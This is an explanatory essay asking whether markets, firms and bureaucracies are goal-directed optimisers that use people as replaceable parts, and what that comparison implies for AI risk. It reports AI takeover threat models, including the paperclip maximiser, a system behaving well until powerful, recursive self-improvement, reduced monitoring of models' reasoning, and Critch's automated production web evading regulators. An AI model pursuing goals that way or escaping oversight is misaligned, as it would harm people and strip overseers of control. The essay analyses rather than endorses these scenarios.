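# Markets, bureaucracies and economies as goal-directed systems that act through people

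## What it would mean for an economy to have a goal and use people to reach it

Some writers hold that a market, a bureaucracy or a whole economy behaves like an optimising agent whose working parts are replaceable people. The comparison is common in debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), where some use it to explain the danger of a powerful system with the wrong goal and others to argue that such systems are not new. A firm is the clearest example.

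Suppose an insurance company has four hundred managers and clerks in 1995. By 2025 all of them have left or died, and none of the current staff ever met them. The company still raises its premiums after a stormy winter, contests its largest claims and buys small rivals when they falter. At one point a soft-hearted head of claims began to pay disputed claims quickly, but costs rose, and within a year the directors had appointed a stricter successor.

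The claim is that this company has a goal, presumably profit, which outlasts everyone who works there, and that the staff are the means of reaching it. Some people extend the claim to markets and economies, with whole populations in place of the staff.

The episode with the head of claims is better evidence that the company has a goal than the turnover of staff is, because something pushed the company away from its usual conduct and the company returned to it. Turnover alone is not enough to show a goal, since a river keeps its course for centuries while all its water changes, and nobody thinks the river has a goal.

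### Thermostats, kitchen robots and clerks

A *goal-directed system* reaches much the same outcome from many starting points and corrects course when something disturbs it. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees brings a room close to that temperature whether it starts at 12 degrees or 17, and turns the boiler back on if someone opens a window. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), an essay on how organisms come to act, takes these two features from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. It calls them plasticity (finding the same path from different starting points) and persistence (returning to the path after a disturbance), and holds that neither requires intention.

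That definition is broad, perhaps too broad, because it includes a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim and rolls back if nudged. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early paper in what became cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, argues that purposeful behaviour also requires negative feedback, meaning signals from the goal that restrain any output that would overshoot it. The marble receives no such signals, whereas the thermostat gets them from its sensor and the insurance company gets them from its quarterly accounts.

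An *agent*, a more demanding concept, is a system organised to hold goals and representations of the world, and to use the representations in pursuing the goals. The philosopher Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* gives three conditions for agency: states that encode how things are, states that encode how the system would have them be, and a capacity to act on both. Suppose a kitchen robot has the task of making tea, and its map puts the tea in the left-hand cupboard. If someone has moved the tea to the right-hand cupboard, the robot still goes left, finds nothing, corrects the map and searches elsewhere. The error shows that the map helps guide the robot's actions, whereas a simple thermostat has almost no map that could be wrong.

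An *optimiser* is a process that tends to push the world towards states that score higher on some measure. The *objective function* is that measure written as a mathematical function *f*, which gives each state of the world *x* a number *f(x)*. For the thermostat, one could write *f(T)* = −|*T* − 20|, where *T* is the temperature of the room. The score is zero at 20 degrees and lower at any other temperature, so the thermostat can reach the maximum and stay there. For a firm, the usual candidate is profit, which is revenue minus costs. Profit has no fixed maximum, so a firm that really maximised it would always have a reason to look for more.

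The word "optimiser" is only worth using for a process that itself raises its score on some function, and does so across a fair range of circumstances. A high score alone is not enough, because anyone can invent a function on which a stone scores highly, such as how still it lies.

An *actuator* is the part of a control system that carries out its actions in the world, such as the valve on the boiler or the robot's arm. In the insurance company, the actuator is a person acting in a role. A *role* is a position with set tasks and incentives that different people can fill, and an *institution* is a lasting set of rules and roles that organises what people do. When a clerk in the claims office reads a file, applies the company's rule on flood damage and signs a refusal, the signature does for the company what the valve does for the boiler. But the clerk is also an agent, more like the kitchen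 robot than the valve and much more capable than either, and may think the refusal unjust, delay it for a month, or lose the file on purpose. One of the main disagreements between the views is how much this affects what the company ends up doing.

### Markets, firms, bureaucracies and economies

People who make the claim often treat these four as one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) defines a market as an institution in which individuals or collective agents exchange goods and services. The wheat market, for example, has no employees or head office. The concept also covers the large-scale effects of many exchanges, such as a change in the general level of prices, which no buyer or seller need have chosen. A firm operates within markets, but inside it hierarchy and administration coordinate activity, as prices do outside. The economy is wider than both and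 covers all the productive and distributive activity of a region or country, including markets, the laws that frame them, households, corporations and, in many countries, a state sector.

Bureaucracy is a way of organising work that firms and governments share. The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of his *Economy and Society*, lists its features: fixed areas of responsibility, a hierarchy of offices, written files, specialised training, full-time officials, and general rules that a newcomer can learn. Weber thought a bureaucracy had the same character whether its authority was "private" or "public", and regarded the very large capitalist enterprises as the strictest examples. The insurance company is therefore both a firm and a bureaucracy. Weber's list describes an ideal type, a deliberately pure model, and the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Weberian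 Bureaucracy* (2021) warns against reading it as a description of how real offices run.

The claim could easily hold for one of these systems and fail for another. The insurance company's accounts give it a score, and its directors read them and can move staff in response. A ministry has directors and staff but often no single score. A market produces prices, but no one in it has the job of comparing the overall result with a target. An economy contains firms with conflicting goals. Two insurers after the same customer cannot both get the contract, so even a proof that each maximises profit would not establish whether the economy as a whole maximises anything, or what.

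### The intentional stance

Most attempts to settle whether an institution has goals rely on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. Someone taking the *physical stance* works from the state of the computer's components and the laws of nature, which would be far too much work. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes that each part of the program does what its designer meant it to do. An opponent who can do neither will take the *intentional stance* and ask which move would be most rational, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information the machine has.

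Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turns this into a method of prediction. One treats the object as a rational agent, works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. The method works quite well on the insurance company. If one assumes that it wants profit and believes its own flood maps, one can predict that it will charge more for policies in river towns without knowing the names of any of its employees.

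One problem with predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires is that it also works on things that plainly have no beliefs. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, and used the idea to protect a water pump. Dennett adds that a lectern behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. His answer is that attributing beliefs to the lectern gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit.

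Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds the stricter condition that attributing a goal to a system must connect behavior that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and probably no one physiological mechanism connects all those episodes. Saying that the animal wants food does connect them. A single mechanism covers everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. The insurance company looks more like the animal, since higher premiums, lawsuits and takeovers have little in common apart from their bearing on profit. It is less clear whether a market meets this condition. If the responses of buyers and sellers to prices account for everything there is to predict about the wheat market, then talking about what the market wants adds nothing.

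Dennett thought that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact, so goals are not a matter of taste. To show why, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee each motion of the broker's fingers. Unless they also see that many other motions, by many other people, would have had about the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. Dennett compares positions like the broker's to the socket for a spark plug, which can take a variety of devices without changing how the engine runs, and calls them "societal sockets".

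This is the closest Dennett comes to the claim about replaceable people, but his point is much weaker. He attributes the beliefs and desires in the story to the broker and none to the market. He also says that societies have "pivot points", where what happens depends on what somebody believes or wants.

### Three readings of the claim

On the *literal reading*, the institution is an agent. List defends this for some organised groups, arguing that social scientists cannot make sense of what they do without ascribing goals and beliefs to them. The theory of the firm, for example, treats companies as rational actors, and scholars of international relations did the same with the United States and the Soviet Union. On List's argument, if we can't explain how something behaves without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property, just as physicists have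 for believing in gravity.

List does not count pedestrians who happen to be on the same street as a group agent. He also excludes strikers and villagers who cooperate on a shared project, because the agents are still the individuals. A group whose members disagree can qualify, so long as treating it as an agent remains indispensable for explaining what it does. The philosopher Philip Pettit, List's co-author on the subject, has further tests for which groups qualify. The requirement of indispensability is the argument's weak point, because an economist may model a firm as a rational actor for convenience, and a fuller account in terms of directors, contracts and habits might explain as much.

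The *as-if reading* makes a weaker claim, that it is useful to treat the institution as an agent and that nobody should mean more than this by calling it one. In 1971 Dennett said much the same of a chess computer. Calling it an intentional system means only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps to explain and predict its play, and the decision to ascribe them is pragmatic. By 1981 he had gone further, holding that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. If that is right, the as-if reading gradually becomes the literal one as the predictions improve. But Dennett also argued in the 1981 essay that a simple system's states may be about nothing in particular. A thermostat's control mechanism could equally regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about rooms and heat at all. To have beliefs about something in particular,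 a system needs many ways of sensing its surroundings and many ways of acting on them, and a large company has both.

On the *process reading*, an institution steers people towards certain outcomes but is not an agent, and it has no goal or picture of the world. If a flood closes ten of a town's thirty bakeries, the price of bread jumps. The high price attracts new bakers, and after a year or so the price is back near the cost of making a loaf. The same would happen after a fire. The bread market is goal-directed in the thin sense that a thermostat is, even though no baker aims at that price and most would like a higher one.

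Whether an economy is an agent or only a process makes a practical difference. An agent that meets an obstacle looks for a way around it, including ways nobody has tried, whereas a process may stop or settle somewhere else. Researchers have devised formal tests of goal-directedness to tell such cases apart. The distinction also affects responsibility, since List argues that some group agents can themselves be answerable for what they do. If a market is only a process, the market itself can't be held to account, and a reformer has to change the conditions under which people trade.

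### Hobbes, Smith, Weber and Wiener

The idea is much older than computers. In 1651 Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man, larger and stronger than a natural one, which people build for their own protection. Sovereignty is its soul, magistrates and other officers are its joints, and the safety of the people is its business. Reward and punishment are the nerves that move every joint to do its duty. Hobbes thus anticipated much later argument by treating incentives as the means by which the whole moves its parts. In his account, however, people make the artificial man and give it its purpose.

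Adam Smith's version has no maker. In *Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith observes that each person who puts capital to its most valuable use at home helps make society's annual revenue as large as possible, without intending to or knowing by how much. An "invisible hand" leads such a person to promote "an end which was no part of his intention". AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith's Invisible Hand* recounts his earlier use of the phrase in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, where the hand leads the rich to share out the necessities of life almost as evenly as if everyone had owned an equal portion of the earth. Both passages fit the process reading because, although Smith calls the result an end, the only intentions in either are those of merchants and rich people, who intend something else.

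Weber describes the professional official as, in most cases, "only a small cog" in a mechanism that sets the official's route and that the official can neither start nor stop. When an official leaves, someone else always fills the post. Weber's best example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who spent years making his ministers dependent on him. When he resigned, he was surprised to see them carry on as if some minor figure had left.

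It is less obvious whose goal a bureaucracy serves. Weber says that it will work for anyone who gains control of it, so an enemy who occupies a country needs to change only the top officials. This suggests that a bureaucracy has no aim of its own. But Weber also says that officials share an interest in keeping the apparatus going, and that where "reasons of state" are ambiguous, the power interests of the bureaucracy decide the outcome. Both remarks can be true if the bureaucracy obeys whoever is at the top on most matters and protects itself on a few. Later writers have tended to take up only one of them.

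The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who co-wrote the 1943 paper on feedback, extended the comparison to machines that make decisions. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) argues that when an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it hardly matters that they are flesh and blood. Wiener considers bureaus, armies, large laboratories and corporations to be machines in the sense that matters, with a machine's danger of giving us exactly what we asked for. He illustrates this danger with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a sum of money and an agent of his son's employer brings it to the door as consolation for the son's death at the factory.

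Wiener did not conclude that such machines have purposes of their own. The Dominican friar Père Dubarle had imagined a "machine à gouverner", a governing machine that would collect data on a whole society and decide policy. Wiener thought it far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but he feared that some people would use such machines, or political techniques just as mechanical, to control the rest. Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* had gone further, describing machines that conquer mankind by using men as their "subordinate organs". Wiener quoted the idea with approval as a warning, but treated it as a figure of speech.

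## The view that markets and corporations are already non-human optimisers

In December 2017, within two weeks of each other, the science fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang argued that corporations are already powerful artificial systems with the wrong goals. Butler and Wiener had used the idea of machines that employ people as a warning. Stross and Chiang meant it as something closer to a description, though they drew different lessons from it.

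### Corporations as "slow AI"

Stross (2017), speaking at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He dated their invention to some time between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let anyone pay a fee to register a company as a legal person. He argued that a corporation is clearly artificial, has goals and acts on them. In his account, it keeps employees only as long as they do their jobs, and it can replace them much as a body replaces its cells. Even chief executives can be replaced, and the film producer Harvey Weinstein had lost his position a couple of months before the talk.

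Stross compared corporations with the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It can improve itself but can't change its goal, so it eventually tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips. People found companies for more ordinary purposes, such as making cars, brewing beer or selling life insurance, but all these companies need revenue to avoid bankruptcy or a takeover by a bigger company. AI researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of systems with different final goals to pursue the same means. When sales don't bring in enough, Stross adds, companies lobby or bribe to change the rules in their favour.

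His main example is the car. He says the motor industry begins to look like a paperclip maximiser when taken together with oil, road-building and accident insurance, though it is not a pure one on its own. As a side effect, he says, about 1.25 million people die on the roads each year. In the 1960s Ernest Marples, the British transport minister, oversaw deep cuts to the railways while he owned shares in a company that built motorways.

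*The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 blog post, suggested that a system like this could work well for a long time and then go wrong. For generations, companies made money mostly by inventing things and pleasing customers, so pursuing profit stayed close to what was good for people. The two diverged once companies could reshape their surroundings instead. People who worry about AI describe the same pattern, in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. The post presents this as quick speculation, with "about a million caveats".

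Stross compares a company's need for money to a mammal's need to breathe, but the comparison arguably weakens his case. Mammals need air but don't try to breathe as much as possible, and a company that must earn enough to survive need not try to earn as much as it can. Whether firms maximise profit is an empirical question. Stross grants that existing corporations, unlike the paperclip maximiser, have several aims, including growth and carrying out the wishes of whoever is in charge.

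Stross wanted to use the comparison to make a forecast. If corporations are old AIs, their history should show how new ones will behave and how well we can restrain them. Regulation has sometimes worked, for example by bringing seat belts and crumple zones to cars. But industries capture their regulators, who tend to come from the firms they oversee, and laws often come late. Uber had operated for eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross expected AI that changes faster than companies do to escape the law even more easily. In 2017 he also saw little evidence that self-directed AI was coming soon. He was wrong about that, and now that AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, his worry about slow laws is more pressing.

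### Chiang on runaway capitalism

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) opens with Elon Musk's example of an AI designed to pick strawberries. The AI keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang suggested that many technologists take it seriously because they are used to companies that behave this way, growing as fast as they can and trying to eliminate every competitor.

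The strawberry picker lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise one's own condition, so it doesn't evaluate whether its plan is a good idea. Chiang thinks corporations lack insight too, even though people run them, because capitalism doesn't reward managers for using theirs. He thinks it also erodes their insight by getting them to accept "whatever the market decides" as the meaning of "good". For example, when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings, though somebody at the company could presumably see that this might harm the drivers.

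This claim is more interesting than the claim that companies are greedy, because it explains what happens to the values of the people inside. They keep their values, but those values have little effect on what the company does. Chiang supports the claim with only a handful of cases, all from technology companies. His remedy is also hard to reconcile with his diagnosis. He wants companies to acquire insight while keeping capitalism, but if insight is a disadvantage in the market, a company that acquired it would presumably lose ground to its rivals.

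Chiang thought that the technologists' fears of AI were probably sincere but that this did not mean they "reflect a real threat". In his view, Silicon Valley had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Psychologists call this projection, attributing to others what one would rather not see in oneself. The writer Cory Doctorow, on Boing Boing (2017), grouped Chiang and Stross with himself and read Stross as making the projection argument too. Stross does call Musk's alarm "curiously mirror-blind", but most of his talk uses corporations to predict what AI will do, which would make little sense if the fear of AI were only a fear of corporations.

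### Land's identity thesis

The British philosopher Nick Land goes further than either of them. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) said that this identity, meaning that the two have the same ends, was the only question that had guided his interests for twenty years. The blog essay *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, by The Dangerous Maybe, stresses that Land means a strict identity, so that "capitalism" and "artificial intelligence" are two names for one thing.

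The evidence he gave in 2014 is thin because it rests on shared vocabulary. He observed that people who write about markets and people who build intelligent machines keep using the same terms, such as self-organisation, emergence and spontaneous order, and he asked whether the two subjects are really separate. But two fields can share a term and still study different things, as chemistry and economics do with "equilibrium".

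In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land describes capitalism as the reverse of a thermostat, a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry stimulate each other, so that growth leads to faster growth. In his account, it has no purpose beyond this, and "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." In his 1993 essay *Machinic Desire*, he had called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from its enemy's resources. The journalist Matthew d'Ancona takes this as a claim that causes can run backwards in time. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a 2026 profile of Land, takes the enemy to be mankind.

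The feedback loop doesn't depend on the metaphysics. In the interview *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Vincent Lê says that competing producers have to put most of their profits into better methods of production, because those who spend the profits on themselves fall behind. The better methods bring in more profit, which has to be reinvested too. In his account, improving production starts as a means of getting things people want and eventually becomes the end.

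A loop like that could direct a great deal of human work without anyone wanting the overall result. It is less clear that the loop has a goal, since it lacks the negative feedback that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow required. A forest fire also feeds on its own growth, but it usually stops at a wide river. To show that capitalism has a goal, Land would need examples of it getting around obstacles to its growth in ways that the ordinary aims of investors and managers do not explain. Lê notes that the economist Ludwig von Mises, whom Land admires, rejected the idea of the market as an autonomous machine and always traced it to the conscious decisions of individuals.

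Land also concedes in the interview that shares, money and other ordinary property exist only with the permission of a political authority. He thinks a theory of capitalism has to explain how capital could protect itself without that permission. If capital cannot yet do this, the society it depends on still has considerable influence over it.

### Recent versions

By the mid-2020s the comparison had spread beyond novelists and Land's readers. In his September 2025 essay *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, the economist Brad DeLong called markets, bureaucracies, democracies, ideologies, corporations and professions "slow-AI". A market, for instance, turns scattered knowledge of what people want and what is scarce into prices that guide production. Drawing on Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, DeLong argues that large societies would sink into chaos and poverty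 without such systems, but that the systems are also terrifying for people "caught in their gears".

DeLong's list stretches the idea a long way. The institutions on it all process information and coordinate people by rules, but doing so doesn't require a goal, and it is hard to say what a democracy or the legal profession maximises. He makes a better case that institutions resemble computers than that they are optimisers.

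In *Cognitive Mercantilism*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao (2026) regards market capitalism as the "first planetary intelligence" and concludes that the panic about AI is mistaken. Before capitalism, mercantilists thought of wealth as a fixed stock of land and precious metal, and of ordinary people as labour to command. Rao believes many people now think of intelligence the same way, as something scarce that a few brains produce, and so expect AI to leave billions with nothing useful to do. Better farming freed people for other work and gave them more to eat, though it might once have seemed likely to leave millions of "useless mouths".

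The parallel with ploughs is some comfort about jobs, if people again find other things to do. But ploughs never had goals, so the parallel doesn't ease the fear that an AI system might pursue a goal of its own.

Nick Couldry, a media scholar, accepts that fear in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). He discusses a September 2026 post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who warned that the company could rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning to check what they were doing. Pachocki proposed pacing the move to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems take over their own further development, rather than calling for a halt, and described it as "the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Couldry sees that reasoning as a symptom of the real disease, capitalism. He thinks a deep conflict with human life is inevitable when companies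 and countries develop very powerful computation almost entirely for economic ends.

"Inevitable" is too strong for the evidence Couldry gives. He reports that OpenAI decided three weeks later not to release its next model for the time being, despite commercial reasons to go ahead. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) recommend separating the technology's faults, such as mixing up facts, from those of the social and political system around it. They think the system has more influence on how companies develop and use AI. Under their distinction, a publicly owned laboratory in Couldry's example would also struggle to read its models' reasoning, but it might face less pressure to carry on regardless.

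Chris Dillow, who also writes from the left, places responsibility on particular people. In *Marx on AI* (2026), he argues that some capitalists will decide how to use the technology and will do so in their own interests. If he is right, the people at the top are not simply interchangeable.

### Alexander's reply to Chiang

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang within weeks in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Alexander had earlier used the name "Moloch" for competition that drives people to results nobody wants, so he accepted Chiang's comparison. He wrote that evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and that a future AI could belong to the same class of non-human optimisers. Such a system can contain knowledge of human values and still not act on it. Facebook's employees all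 know that people enjoy offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge.

Alexander objected to Chiang using the likeness between corporations and AI as a reason to doubt that such AI will ever exist. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but that is no reason to doubt that black holes exist. Alexander thought Chiang's argument was worse than that, because corporations and AI share a real mechanism. A fusion power plant would work in some ways like a star, but it would be very strange to conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that no one will ever build the other kind. If anything, an existing example of a mechanism is evidence that the mechanism can work.

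Alexander, a psychiatrist, is reluctant to tell even his own patients that they are projecting, because it is an easy way to dismiss a real worry. A woman who says that her husband hates their children may be right. One can also invent a story that explains anyone's ideas as projection. For example, one could say that Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because he was a superstar who drew resources away from the humanities.

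Finally, he argued that Chiang had the history wrong. Concern about AI started with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, not with Silicon Valley billionaires, and Stephen Hawking supported it before the billionaires did. He compared this to Hollywood, whose record of harassment has no bearing on whether its celebrities are right to warn about global warming.

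None of this shows that AI is dangerous, and Alexander did not claim it did. He said he would answer an argument about AI itself if Chiang made one. A reader replied that Chiang had made one in the essay, where he wrote that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that a benevolent genie is as plausible as a destroyer. Another reader pointed out that this hardly helps Chiang, because if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, we have no reason to think most of them would be safe to live with.

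Several of Alexander's commenters thought he had missed the point. Komponisto summarised Chiang as saying that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons tech billionaires think AI is, and added that this supports the view that AI is safe only if one already thinks capitalism is safe. Yodelyak argued that the two dangers are connected, because the companies most likely to build a runaway AI care about little except money.

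The commenters are right that most of Chiang's essay would still hold if AI turned out to be very dangerous. But Chiang also wrote that fears of AI don't reflect a real threat and explained them as projection, so Alexander was answering a claim Chiang made.

Chiang's later work better separates AI from corporations. In 2021, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he argued that programs were unlikely to keep designing ever better versions of themselves. That argument doesn't depend on corporations, and it looks weaker now that OpenAI's chief scientist treats self-improvement as something to plan for. In *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (2023), Chiang says the catastrophe to fear is AI in the hands of corporations that wreck the environment and the working class for the sake of shareholders. By capitalism he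 means an arrangement in which people with money profit from the work of others, and he explicitly excludes trade at market prices.

### What a corporation does better than one person

Alexander's reply leaves open how much the history of corporations can teach us about AI. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) considered corporations intelligent agents, thought the risk of a robot takeover very small, and urged people to work out the rights and duties of the artificial creatures that already existed. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses corporations to test the argument that AI will lead to disaster. Roughly, the argument is that superhuman systems will pursue goals, that these goals will probably be bad for us, and that the systems will achieve them. Corporations seem to fit much of this description, but humanity has survived them, so the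 argument may prove too much. The natural reply is that corporations are not superhuman in the ways that matter.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: minds much faster than ours, combinations of many minds, and minds that think higher-quality thoughts. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, corporations come closest to combinations of many minds. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have discovered general relativity.

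How far a corporation can outperform its individual members depends largely on whether they can divide the task. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the example of Boeing, whose best airliner is far better than any that one of its engineers could design alone. One engineer understands engines and another understands wings, so together they know more than any one person can, even if none of them is the best in the world at their specialty.

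Choosing a move in a game is much harder to divide among people. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. The company could follow its strongest player's advice, but the rest of the staff would add little. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won an internet game against a team that anyone in the world could join.

Simple arithmetic shows why extra people help so slowly. Suppose the quality of each person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. A company asks *n* people for one idea each and keeps the best. Its average quality is 100 + 20*m*, where *m* is the expected value of the largest of *n* independent draws from a standard bell curve.

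| People asked | *m* | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 |

Going from a hundred people to a thousand adds only 15 points. The result is still impressive, since one person working alone would reach 165 about once in 1,700 attempts. But the company's best idea is always one that somebody in it was able to have.

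Real companies probably do worse than this, for two reasons. Colleagues with similar training tend to have similar ideas, so their attempts are not independent. Managers also may not recognise the best idea. When the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, experts thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. A committee of Go experts would very likely have rejected the move if a junior employee had suggested it.

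On the other hand, the arithmetic leaves out conversation. People improve each other's ideas, and a commenter on AISafety.info's article suggested that a clever enough organisation of ordinary minds could do the work of a greater one. Nobody knows how far this can go. Most companies are probably nowhere near the limit, because, as *The UFAI among us*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, observes, they pass information down a hierarchy well and up it badly. (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI".)

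Companies do worst on speed. The insurance company with four hundred staff can work on hundreds of claims at once, far more than a single clerk could. But a disputed claim that must go through an assessor, a lawyer and a director takes longer than any one of them would need to decide it. Engineers distinguish *throughput*, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from *latency*, the delay before any one piece of work is finished. Hiring more people raises throughput but does little to reduce latency, and often increases it. Companies' slowness is one reason governments can control them at all, since even a slow legislature can catch up.

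### Limits that would not bind an AI

Many of these limits exist because companies rely on human brains. An AI could run on faster hardware. Arbital adds that it could make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, whereas a company has to recruit strangers who must explain things to each other. It could build a bigger mind for problems that need a single large one. It could also rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, which no company can do to its employees.

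By late 2026 part of this had happened. Large teams of AI agents were working on single problems, and AI systems had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for generations. At least in mathematics, then, their best ideas were ones that no human expert had had. Software can check a mathematical proof line by line, however strange it looks, so nobody has to recognise that the idea behind it is good. There is no such check for business strategy, so an AI system that needs a manager's approval for each plan can carry out only the plans that the manager recognises as good or is willing to take on trust.

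Perfect cooperation between copies is still an assumption, and some limits don't depend on intelligence. A drug trial, for example, takes months whoever designs it. A company also operates among rival companies, governments and customers that are roughly as intelligent as it is and think at the same speed. An AI system might face comparable rivals if several developers had equally capable systems, but Arbital warns that a developer with a two-month lead could get far ahead if its system began to improve itself quickly.

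Corporations also depend on the consent of the people in them. An executive may pass up a profitable crime for fear of prison, and Arbital notes that even tobacco companies are made up of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. An AI system with few or no human staff would lack that restraint, so the fact that corporations have not destroyed us is poor evidence that such a system with a similar goal would not.

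## The view that competition can steer people without any agent behind it

Stross and Chiang attributed the problem to corporations having the wrong goal. Other writers think things can go badly even if no company has a wrong goal, because competition can push all companies towards a result that none of them wants. On this view, no mind directs the outcome, and replacing the people involved would not change it.

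### Marx's capitalist and Alexander's fish farmers

Karl Marx gave the classic version of this view in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). A weaver who sells cloth to buy bread can stop once there is bread on the table. A capitalist starts with money, buys materials and labour, and sells the product for more money. Since the aim is more money, each round leads to another. Marx calls this person "capital personified", meaning that we can predict most of what capitalists do in business from their position.

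Marx compares the capitalist with a miser. Both pile up wealth without limit, but the miser does so by temperament, while the capitalist is driven by a social mechanism in which he is one wheel. Lê described the same pressure. A mill owner who spends the year's profits on a country house while a rival buys better looms will eventually lose on price and have to close. The owners who remain are those who reinvested, whatever they wanted to do with the money. Marx writes that competition confronts them as "external coercive laws", and in his preface he declines to hold individual capitalists responsible for the system they live in.

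Some of Marx's best evidence is in a footnote. In 1863, twenty-six pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, asked for a law limiting children's work. They deplored the evils of the trade but said that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent those evils. Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts the following year. The case supports Marx's view of competitive pressure, but it also shows that people under such pressure may fully understand their situation and find a way out of it.

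Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) is the best-known modern version of this view. The name comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", where Moloch, a god to whom parents sacrificed their children, stands for a cruel civilisation. Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone hates it, and answers "Moloch". He means this as a figure of speech and does not think anybody is in charge.

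His clearest example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from any one farm costs every farm $1 a month, so when all of them pollute they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone runs one, each farm earns $700. An owner who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra pollution, however many others have already done so. Once 400 owners have switched off, pollution costs every farm $400 a month, and even the polluters earn only $600, less than when everyone filtered. But each of them would still lose $299 a month by switching the filter back on alone.

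Alexander thinks the same thing happens wherever people compete over one measure and can get ahead on it by sacrificing something else they value. The first to make the sacrifice gains, the rest follow, and everyone ends up in about the same relative position but worse off. He doesn't claim that competition always ends this way. He names several things that hold it back, including spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and a business's need to partly please its customers to win their money.

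### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to describe what such cases have in common. A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person stops at a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different points. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

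The walkers presumably want to eat there, but Critch's main story, the "production web", describes a process that leads to an outcome nobody wants. It begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines planning with an understanding of language. Technology firms use it to build management assistants, and managers soon find that the software can do nearly all of their work, including settling quarrels among staff. Companies that use the software act faster and make more deals, so other companies fall behind and face growing pressure to adopt it.

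Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities then start trading with one another. Together with new factories whose robots can build almost anything, they form a web that can run without any company outside it. One company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap. Because banks run by people are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would have used to follow what was going on.

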